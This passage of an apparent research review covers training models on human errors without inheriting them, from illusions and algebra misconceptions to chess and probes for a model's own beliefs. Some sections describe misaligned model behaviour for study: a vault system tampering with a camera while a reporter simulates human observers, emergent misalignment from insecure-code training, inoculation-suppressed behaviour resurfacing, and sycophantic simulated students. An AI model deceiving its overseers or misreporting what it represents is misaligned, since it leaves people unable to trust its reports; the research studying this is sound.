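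The remaining option is to retrain the shared encoder, as AligNet does with its student models. Every readout then uses the human-like representation, so human knowledge can improve the system's own estimates. The system can still model a bias without sharing it if the encoder keeps the relevant distinction large enough that later noise doesn't erase it. For example, one readout can ignore the difference between the mushrooms to predict people's judgments, while another amplifies it to identify the species.

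However, the similarity loss isn't guaranteed to preserve the distinction, and developers can't recover the original representation unless they kept a copy. Cheung (2026) argues more broadly in *Beneficial Misalignment* that forcing a system to process information as people do limits it to human performance.

### Measuring both properties before and after training

Researchers could test the inheritance argument much as they could test Centaur, by measuring how well a network predicts human errors and how often it makes those errors itself, before and after human-like training. They would need pictures that people misjudge in a known way.

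The measurements before training matter because a network can make human-like errors without learning them from people. Mao and colleagues trained several vision networks to identify the darker of two rectangles, using only pictures without illusions. The networks were over 95% accurate on new pictures without illusions, but less accurate when the background made equally dark rectangles look different to people.

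No published study of similarity-based alignment appears to have made all of these measurements. The closest is Mao and colleagues' main experiment, which trained a model's answers instead of its similarities. The researchers produced 19,000 realistic pictures, half of which contained a color illusion. In a contrast illusion, one of two identical patches looks darker because its background is brighter. In a stripe illusion, dark stripes make two identical surfaces look different. In a filter illusion, an athlete's uniform might look red although the picture contains no red pixels. Five people judged each picture, and the researchers kept an illusion only if it deceived most of them.

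They then trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on two kinds of question. For questions about colors "based on pixel values", the training answer was the correct one, and for questions about colors "based on human perception", it was the answer people had given. The table shows the model's answers to new illusion pictures before and after this training.

| Illusion | Correct about the pixels | Human error about the pixels | Correct about human perception |
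|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 35.4% → 83.9% | 41.2% → 6.9% | 37.4% → 79.0% |
| Stripe | 30.3% → 84.5% | 35.2% → 9.8% | 40.1% → 76.7% |
| Filter | 20.0% → 68.0% | 67.8% → 24.3% | 64.6% → 82.3% |

Before the training, the model answered both questions similarly. Afterwards, it predicted human errors better and made far fewer of them itself. Training a system on human errors therefore doesn't have to make it repeat them in its own answers.

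But unlike a network trained on similarity judgments, this model had the help of true answers in its training data and of questions that specified whether they were about the pixels or about human perception. Mao and colleagues don't say which weights they trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's representation became more human-like. Since the same process produced the training and test pictures, the model may also have learned patterns that wouldn't help with other illusions.

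They also trained one copy of the model only on people's answers and another only on true answers, then asked both about colors without mentioning pixels or perception. The copy trained on true answers gave true answers over 90% of the time for contrast and stripe illusions. Training on people's answers had a weaker effect. The copy trained on people's answers is closer to the case in the inheritance argument, because nothing in its training marked those answers as mistaken. But the researchers report its answers only to questions that didn't specify pixels or perception, so it is unclear whether it could still compare the actual colors when asked to.

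## Training a model to reproduce errors it does not adopt

Algebra answers are indisputably right or wrong, so researchers can train a language model on students' mistakes and check separately whether it reproduces them and whether it still solves equations correctly. Such a model could play a student for trainee teachers to practice with, or help a tutoring program recognize a particular mistake and explain it instead of only marking the answer wrong.

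### Learning one misconception

Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, wrote a program that solves equations step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 mistakes that are common in secondary schools. For example, the correct next step for 5x = 2(x + 6) is 5x = 2x + 12, which gives x = 4. A student who multiplies only the first term in the brackets writes 5x = 2x + 6 and gets x = 2.

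The researchers wanted a model that makes one such mistake wherever it applies and solves all other equations correctly, as a real student might. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 2,000 correct solutions for each type of equation, which brought its accuracy to at least 90%. They then trained copies of it on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception.

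In one misconception, the student adds the number in front of the brackets instead of multiplying by it, so 5x = 2(x + 6) becomes 5x = 2 + x + 6. After 100 examples, the model made this mistake in under 1% of the equations where it applies, and after 800, in about 90%. But the model also got worse at equations where the mistake doesn't apply. Its accuracy on those was 64.1% after 100 examples and 19.8% after 3,200. (The paper also gives these two figures once as accuracy on all equations, but its other numbers fit only the narrower reading.)

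The model had therefore become worse at algebra, unlike the student, who can still solve those equations. Its errors there weren't a human bias, since students don't make them. When trained on another misconception, the model lost accuracy but rarely made the mistake it was shown. Some students multiply both factors of a product in brackets by the number outside, so that 2(3 × 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 2 × 4. After 3,200 examples, the model did this only 9.38% of the time, while its overall accuracy had fallen from 79.5% to 18.77%.

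Mixing in correct solutions solved most of the problem. With one correct example for every four examples of the addition mistake, accuracy rose from 23.15% to 87.43%, and with equal numbers it reached 90.81%. On problems where the mistake applied, the model still made it over 90% of the time. Results were similar for most of the other misconceptions.

This experiment covers only linear equations with one unknown, and the program applies each mistake without exception, which real students often don't do. The remedy also requires correct solutions. These are in unlimited supply for algebra, but someone training a model on people's risky choices would first have to decide which choices were correct.

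### Learning many misconceptions

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three small models and added a second kind of training. Besides the "novice student", which learns one misconception, they trained an "expert tutor" on ten at once, with 100 to 800 examples of each. The novice lost accuracy as before. The tutor learned to reproduce the misconceptions, and its accuracy at solving equations rose from 93% to 98%. It needed no correct examples at this stage, although it had already been trained on 2,000 for each type of equation.

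This is surprising because one might expect ten kinds of mistake to do more damage than a single kind. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on several error patterns helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, but they did not test this.

The tutor's scoring suggests a more specific version of the paper's explanation. Some of the ten misconceptions apply to every type of equation, so the tutor can score well both on these and on correct solutions only if the prompt specifies which answer to give. A novice can fit every training example without using that information, by always making its one mistake. A tutor that didn't use it could only guess, because its training examples give several different wrong answers for the same type of equation. If this is right, removing the information from the tutor's training prompts should lower its accuracy too. This explanation would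 explain why the tutor's accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose.

The tutor needs a lot of data. With 80 examples of each misconception, it learned only one of the ten to the researchers' standard of 90%. A class of 20 or 30 students could not supply enough examples, especially of rare misconceptions.

Both kinds of model also need to be trained on the student's working. When trained on final answers alone, they reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they were given. One reason is that an answer may not show which rule the student followed. For 5x = 2(x + 6), multiplying only the first term in the parentheses by 2 gives x = 2, and so does adding the 2 instead of multiplying by it.

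School tests usually record only final answers, and many human errors have no written steps. A pedestrian who overestimates how long a car will take to reach her can't write down how she made the estimate. The success with algebra may therefore not extend to errors of perception.

### Simulated students that give up too easily

A simulated student also has to respond to its teacher. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) found in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* that language models told to play a student tend to abandon the student's mistake as soon as anyone objects to it.

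Suppose a student works out 82 − 25 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and answers 63 instead of 57. The teacher could address this mistake by explaining how to borrow from the tens column, give advice about a different mistake, or say only that the answer is wrong. A student with a stable misconception should be much more likely to reach 57 after the explanation of borrowing than after either of the other responses.

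Do and colleagues measure this with a Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Here F_T is how often the simulated student switches to the correct answer after feedback that targets the misconception, F_M is the same rate after feedback about a different misconception, and F_G is the rate after the student is told only that it is wrong. The highest possible score is 1, and a simulator that always or never corrects itself scores zero.

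The researchers tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems, the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, corrected itself 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after feedback about the wrong misconception, and 93% after being told only that it was wrong. Its score was about 0.02, and no model scored above 0.14 with any prompt. Models that were better at solving the problems were usually worse at staying in character.

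Before receiving any feedback, the stronger models could often explain the student's mistake coherently. They then solved the problem correctly instead of reproducing the mistake, so they predicted the student's answers poorly. The novice models in the algebra experiments had the opposite problem.

The prompt gave the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the test harder. Do and colleagues also didn't compare the simulators with real students. Some real students would probably check their work and find the mistake after hearing that their answer was wrong, so even a perfect simulation might not score 1.

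Training on examples written by another model improved the scores. In these examples, students changed their answer after targeted feedback and otherwise kept it, asked questions or became confused. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, rose by 0.555 on arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on questions from a real set of multiple-choice tests. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 0.447 and 0.090.

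They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a numerical reward. After targeted feedback, the reward was 1 for switching to the correct answer and −1 for not switching. After the other kinds of feedback, it was −0.5 for switching and 0.5 for not switching. If all three kinds are equally common, the average reward is

⅓(2F_T − F_M − F_G) = ⅔ SFS

so a model that maximizes the reward also maximizes the score. This generally brought further gains. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other, but both sets were mathematical. The score also doesn't measure whether the trained model can still solve the problems when no one has asked it to play a student, which is the ability that the novice models lost.

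### Working back from a wrong answer

Teachers usually see a wrong answer and have to infer the misconception behind it. This resembles reward inference, except that the teacher infers a misconception rather than what the person wants. One answer may fit several misconceptions, but a second problem can help tell them apart. The two students who got x = 2 would give different answers to 5x = 3(x + 4). The one who multiplies only the first term would get x = 2 again, and the one who adds instead of multiplying would get x = 1.75.

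Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, trained one model to infer misconceptions and another to simulate students who have them. Their method, MISTAKE, needs no examples of real students' errors. A language model invents wrong answers to a question. The inference model then describes a misconception that could explain a wrong answer, and the simulation model answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If its answer matches the original wrong answer, the example gets more weight when both models train on it. The researchers call this check cycle consistency.

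For example, the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the difference between the largest and the smallest. If the invented wrong answer is 17, the first model might infer that the student thinks the range is the largest number. The second model would then answer 17, and the example would pass. A vague description such as "does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" would usually fail, because it fits many wrong answers.

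The check can't show that any real student thinks this way. The description "believes that the answer is 17" would pass without explaining anything, and the two models could also agree on a misconception that no student has. Ross and Andreas therefore used 1,857 school mathematics questions for which teachers had written wrong answers and described many of the misconceptions behind them. They tested the models on questions they had kept out of training.

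The gains were modest. Given a misconception, the simulator chose the matching wrong answer 44.43% of the time after training, up from 40.83%. The other model ranked possible misconceptions and scored 1 for placing the true one first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Its average score rose from 0.178 to 0.204. The check was more useful for writing wrong options for tests. Without the method, 22.56% of the wrong answers that the models invented matched one of the teachers'. Among the answers that passed the check, 37.14% did.

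Even GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, solved 92.4% of the questions correctly but, when told a student's misconception, chose the corresponding wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. Knowing the right answer therefore isn't enough to predict a particular wrong one. MISTAKE needs only questions with known answers, so researchers could try it in other subjects, but Ross and Andreas tested it only in mathematics.

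### Labeling whose answer is wanted

A model can learn both an error and the correct answer to the same question if a label in its prompt indicates which one to give. In this method, called conditioning, the model learns the probability of an answer given the question and the label, rather than the question alone.

Suppose that 80% of the training answers to 5x = 2(x + 6) are x = 2, from students, and 20% are x = 4, from a textbook. Without labels, a model minimizes its log loss by giving x = 2 a probability of 0.8. If the same answers are labeled "student" or "textbook", the model can distinguish the two sources, and it minimizes the loss by giving x = 2 a probability of 1 after "student" and 0 after "textbook".

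Mao and colleagues' questions about colors worked this way, since each specified whether it was about pixel values or human perception. A label can also be arbitrary. For example, researchers trained models to make errors only when the prompt contains the name "Bob".

Labels don't determine what the model will do when a prompt has none. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a way to control this. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model then uses both Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. But when the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

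They explain this by how likely the model already was to produce each training example. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The log loss on a Spanish answer is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Training changes a model to reduce its loss, so when the instruction is present there is little pressure to make the model speak Spanish in general. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that only prompts describing the unwanted habit worked. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training suppressed it better afterwards.

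The same approach might let developers train a model on human errors without the model adopting them, by first telling it that the answers come from a mistaken person. The model would still be able to produce the errors, because inoculation suppresses behavior without erasing it. Tan and colleagues were able to bring suppressed behavior back with a suitable prompt. That is a weakness if the behavior is dangerous, but a model of human errors needs to produce them on request.

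Errors could also come back when no one has asked for them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to revive a suppressed behavior if they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training, even if the wording was different. The evidence is a correlation in two sizes of one family of models. A tutoring program might therefore start making a student's mistakes because a question resembles the ones it saw when it learned to simulate students.

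*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced such leakage by leaving the instruction off a small set of training examples that showed only the desired behavior. Sonkar and colleagues' remedy of mixing in correct solutions is similar, because it also gives the model examples of what to do when no one wants the error.

The wording of the label also affects which behaviors it suppresses. When Tan and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws, the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. Telling the models during training that they were "a malicious, evil assistant" mostly prevented this, but they still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. Similarly, a label such as "you are bad at mathematics" might prevent a general decline but leave the particular misconception in the model's ordinary answers. This is a guess, because no experiment described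 here has tested inoculation on human misjudgments.

### Learning which sources to believe

Labels can also affect what a model comes to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a small language model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. The training data also contained questions about the aliases with their answers, such as "What did xyz do?", answered "Queen". The answers always agreed with the statements that began with the first string and never with those that began with the second, so the strings distinguished a reliable source from an unreliable one.

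The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about those aliases better if the statements had carried the reliable marker. It had learned to rely less on the unreliable source, even though nothing in the second stage contradicted that source.

This suggests that a model could read a large amount of mistaken human writing without believing all of it, if it can recognize which writing is unreliable. But the difference was small, and in the first stage the model's answers were slightly worse for aliases with false statements than for aliases with none, so it had partly absorbed the false statements. In one test, a third marker that the model had never seen led to better answers than the reliable marker, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. The main experiment used a model with 2.8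 billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models, but the experiment gives little evidence about how current models treat a textbook and a careless student's homework.

### Separate models in chess

Developers can use two models, one to reproduce human errors and one to give correct answers, instead of teaching one model to switch between them. Chess is a good place to try this because programs play far better than any person and there are records of hundreds of millions of human games.

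*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves human chess players will make. It learned from games on the website Lichess and doesn't calculate ahead as a chess engine does. The researchers trained nine versions, each on players at a different rating level, from about 1100 to 1900. Each version was best at predicting players rated close to those it had trained on. The researchers also used Stockfish, a leading engine, to estimate how much people's moves reduced their chances of winning, and trained another network to predict when a player would make a serious mistake.

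Suppose a player rated 1100 is about to attack a rook and has overlooked a threat to her queen. Maia can predict the attack, and Stockfish can calculate that the attack loses the queen. Training Maia on more blunders can't make Stockfish's evaluation worse, because the two programs share no weights. Like Centaur, Maia was trained only on human behavior. If Maia were playing, it would lose the queen too, but alongside an engine it serves only as a model of human play.

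A weakened chess engine can't replace Maia. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead Stockfish could search and found that the stronger versions were better at predicting even weak players' moves. A program that plays as badly as a person doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes. Maia's mistakes are more human. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper about teams of chess programs that is unrelated to the Centaur language model, found most of the human biases it examined in Maia's moves. One exception was people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

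A system with two models still has to combine them. In one form of team chess, a strong program shares a side with a much weaker one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) found that programs built to work with a weaker partner did better in these games than a top engine, although they were worse at ordinary chess. An engine can judge the position correctly and still choose badly for the team, because its best move may require a precise follow-up that its partner won't find.

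Reproducing human errors without adopting them requires a second model that produces the right answers without learning them from people. Chess engines can do this because the rules determine who wins. Algebra programs can too, as can a radar gun that measures a car's speed. No comparable system can determine whether a loss-averse woman should accept a bet on a coin toss.

Newer versions of Maia also show that conditioning can work well within a single network. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the players' ratings along with the position. It predicted human moves better than the separate networks, and the improvement was larger for blunders than for good moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how the network can process the same board differently when only the ratings change. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared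 with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two lists of numbers that it learned, one for weak play and one for strong play:

e = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 is therefore 70% weak and 30% strong. A label can also describe the circumstances of a decision. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gave a network information about the players' clocks. The network's accuracy in predicting moves was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall and 4.92 points higher when players had almost no time left. The two systems also differed in their training data, but scrambling the clock information removed most of the advantage under time pressure.

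Setting a very high rating may not get the best move from such a network, because the strongest people have ratings of around 3000 and the human records contain no examples of play at 5000. Maia-3 also estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes. The network receives the ratings before it computes this estimate, so the estimate probably forecasts how players of that strength would finish the game. Stockfish could correctly evaluate a position as lost while Maia-3 correctly predicts a likely win for the same side in a game between two beginners.

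## Finding which belief is the model's own

Maia-3's estimate of the chances of winning is probably a forecast of human play, not an evaluation of the position. A language model's answer is harder to interpret. If a model answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle, it may have made the mistake itself, or it may have found the right answer and predicted that a person would write the wrong one. To find out which answer the model itself relies on, researchers have to look inside the network or at its behavior in other contexts.

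### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each plan it could carry out, and people judge which predicted videos look good. A plan too complicated for people to follow might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the tampering, but people watching it would see only a diamond.

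Developers could add a reporter, a readout that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal representation. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label. They want a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself represents about the diamond. But they might get a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

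Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get every label right. Both reporters match all the labels, so training favors neither. If people get ten labels wrong, the direct translator doesn't match those ten, but the human simulator still matches all 1,000, so training favors the human simulator. Checking the labels more carefully can remove this advantage, but it can't put the direct translator ahead.

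Only cases where people would be fooled but the label is still right can favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive the people watching. She knows what she did, so she can label the video correctly. If 50 such videos are added to the original 1,000, the human simulator makes 50 errors and the direct translator still makes ten.

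However, a better human simulator could do equally well. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 will label all 50 videos correctly. It fails only when the system exploits a weakness that no person would have thought of, and in those cases no one can supply the correct label.

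Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered judging reporters by how they work. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, so developers could penalize complicated reporters. But if the system represents the vault atom by atom, translating that into "the diamond is gone" may be more complicated than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describes another idea that uses pairs of worlds with identical video. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides the theft. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds. A reporter whose answers differ must be using something besides the video, though not necessarily the diamond's location.

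These are arguments about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a system on which it would fail. They have shown that correct human labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but they haven't shown that training usually produces a human simulator.

For many human biases, better labels are easy to get. The woman who judges lengths as 0.8x + 10 is right about 50 cm gaps. A robot trained to report lengths only from her labels for 50 cm gaps could learn to report either x or 0.8x + 10. One 100 cm gap labeled with a tape measure distinguishes the two rules, because the first gives 100 and the second gives 90.

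### Criteria for a model's own belief

Four properties help identify a representation as the system's own belief: accuracy, coherence, use across tasks, and a causal effect on what the system does.

A system's own estimates should generally match the facts when it has good information about them, though some will be wrong if the system is subject to a bias. A researcher who searches a biased robot's network for the true length of a gap may find it even though the robot never uses it. A representation of what people believe will also be accurate wherever people are right.

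Coherence means that the system's probabilities fit together. If it assigns 0.9 to the diamond being on its pedestal, it should assign about 0.1 to the diamond being anywhere else. However, a mistaken person's beliefs can fit together too, so a good model of that person would pass a test for coherence.

A belief should also be available for different tasks. A robot's estimate of a gap's length should affect the length it reports, which plank it picks up and whether it tries to push a box through.

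The causal test comes closest to separating a system's own estimate from its human model. Suppose that a robot has measured a gap as 100 cm and predicts that the woman will call it 90. A researcher changes the first value to 110 inside the network. If this is the robot's own estimate, the robot should cut a longer plank and also predict that the woman will say 98. If the researcher instead changes only the second value to 98, the prediction should change but the plank should stay at 100 cm. (This assumes that the robot relies on its own measurement and doesn't work out the length from what she says.)

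### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models whose outputs depart from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 kinds of question, producing 96 models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. Another of his rules places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

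The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that each use a weighted sum of one layer's activations to read a piece of information from the network. In the main tests, they trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is also the correct one. A probe could therefore learn to track either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, much as the vault's reporter could learn either rule. Bob's prompts distinguish these possibilities because the model's answers to them can be wrong.

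Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Call this score A. They compared it with a floor, the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

share of the gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

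The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The models evidently still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's answers.

The researchers also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's. These probes didn't switch to tracking the model's output either. This suggests that the networks computed something like both answers for every question, and that the name determined which one they output.

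Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A researcher who looked only at a late layer might have concluded that the model believed Bob's answers.

One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, relies on coherence instead of labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one, and which doesn't give 0.5 to everything. These probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate to begin with and recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers fitted them to all of the prompts instead of only Alice's easy ones, this fell to 15%. Coherence worked poorly here, perhaps because negating a statement changes many of its features besides its truth.

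Half of these models' training required them to report the truth, which encouraged them to represent it. Training a model only on people's answers, as in Centaur's final training, puts less pressure on it to keep the correct answer separate. Some of the prompts are also explicitly about Bob's beliefs, as in "Does Bob think that" a certain city is a capital. When the model gives Bob's answer to these prompts, it is making a true statement about Bob, using something like a human model for a person with one odd belief.

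### Tracking what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both kinds of belief in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the story's main character would believe it.

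The researchers trained a separate pair of probes for each of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads held no detectable information about what Noor believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Some heads contained both pieces of information, so a single probe could sort the statements into all four combinations of true or false and believed or not.

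Without any intervention, Mistral correctly answered two-option questions about Noor's belief 33% of the time when she had missed the swap, which is worse than guessing. It usually named the milk that was really in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's activations while it was answering, in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Accuracy rose to 66% on stories with a false belief, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories in which Noor saw the swap. Shifting the activations in a random direction had almost no effect.

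The same direction also worked on other tasks, but less well. When the model had to predict what a character would do, its accuracy on the false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. So these representations have some causal effect on the model's answers in more than one task. The evidence from a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, is weaker. Its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems to have made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, whether or not she had seen what happened.

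Zhu and colleagues describe the representation of what is true as the model's own belief. But Noor and her milk are fictional, so the probes found something closer to the model's account of the story than to a belief about the real world. Modeling a person does require distinguishing what happened from what she thinks happened, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would rely on outside the story.

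Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how larger models work out a character's belief step by step. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, Llama-3-70B-Instruct first marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. It stores the marks for "second character" and "second object" alongside the second drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the mark "second drink", which it then uses to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

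They tested this by taking activations from a different story and inserting them into the original one. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When the researchers replaced the activations at the end of the prompt after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by that layer. When they did so between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but one would expect it if the inserted activations meant "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 stories that the model could answer correctly without any changes.

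When the text says that one character can see what another is doing, a further lookback adds what the observed character did to the observer's beliefs. The model appears to store the parts and assemble a belief when a question requires it, rather than compile a complete list of each character's beliefs as it reads. A probe applied before the question might therefore find no representation of what Carla believes about the cup, even though the model can answer correctly.

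### Correcting the user instead of describing her

Mistral's usual mistake about Noor was to give its own account of the facts when asked for hers. Larger models make a similar mistake about their users. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is always yes, but when p is false, models often say so instead of confirming that the user believes it.

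*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the 2025 journal version of this study, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, acknowledged over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), models from GPT-4o onward were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the difference was only 1.6%.

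The result for Mary suggests that these models can represent a false belief. The failure is specific to the user's beliefs, and post-training is a plausible cause, because developers train models to correct misinformed people. A model might correctly represent that the user believes p and still reply that p is false.

This may do harm beyond the reply, depending on what happens inside the network. Suppose a user says her key is in the box, but a household robot knows it is in a drawer. If the robot corrects her but still represents her belief, it can predict that she will walk to the box. If its own estimate has replaced her belief in its human model, it will expect her to go to the drawer. Probes for the user's belief, like the ones for Noor's, could distinguish these cases, but the published figures cover only the models' answers, and they can't show how models released in 2026 behave.

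### Playing a character who is wrong

Models also state false beliefs when they play a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether this changes what a model represents as true in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of person from past eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves, and another 120, also false and on the same topics, that the person would have rejected.

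The researchers induced the characters by describing them in the prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers to read, or fine-tuning it on 300 answers in the character's voice. Their most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its usual answers, then trains it further on the character's reflections about himself. For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. They used mostly bad medical advice as the training data for this test.

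The researchers built the probe from 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged zero and true ones averaged one. To test the model's behavior, they had it assert a false statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it other questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

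| Training | Shift of false statements toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(For emergent misalignment, the shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, and the other two figures cover a wider range of false statements.)

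Prompts and biographical examples also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores. The model had taken on the character, since with a descriptive prompt it identified itself as the character every time. All of these methods had some effect on the probe, though, because the character's own false beliefs scored somewhat higher than other falsehoods on the same topics.

Someone who really believed in the ether would also reject the physics that replaced it. Only Open Character Training produced this coherence. After it, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and the probe's scores for truths the character's era rejected also fell. With the lighter methods, those scores showed no clear drop.

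The behavioral tests are also imperfect measures of belief. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of its false statements but only 35% of ordinary true ones, so a model can give up a claim under pressure for reasons other than thinking it false. Within each character, the probe and the challenge test agreed to some extent. The model defended about 7% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the probe's score accounted for about 4% of the variation.

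Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of whether the model believes it. They trained the probe on plain facts and falsehoods, which differ from false claims that educated people once accepted. They use "belief" as shorthand for the probe's score together with the two behavioral tests.

### Do probes find belief or plausibility?

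This doubt applies to any probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false. For ordinary facts, the true statements are also the ones that people believe and that appear often in text. "Paris is the capital of France" has all three properties and "Lyon is the capital of France" has none, so a probe can use any one of them to tell the statements apart. The probe's developers have the same problem as the vault's owners, whose labels fit two different reporters.

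One of the role-play figures supports the objection. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above that of the average falsehood, as expected if the probe responds partly to plausibility. However, the conversation format also shifts the probe's scores, so Sturgeon and colleagues put more weight on differences than on absolute values.

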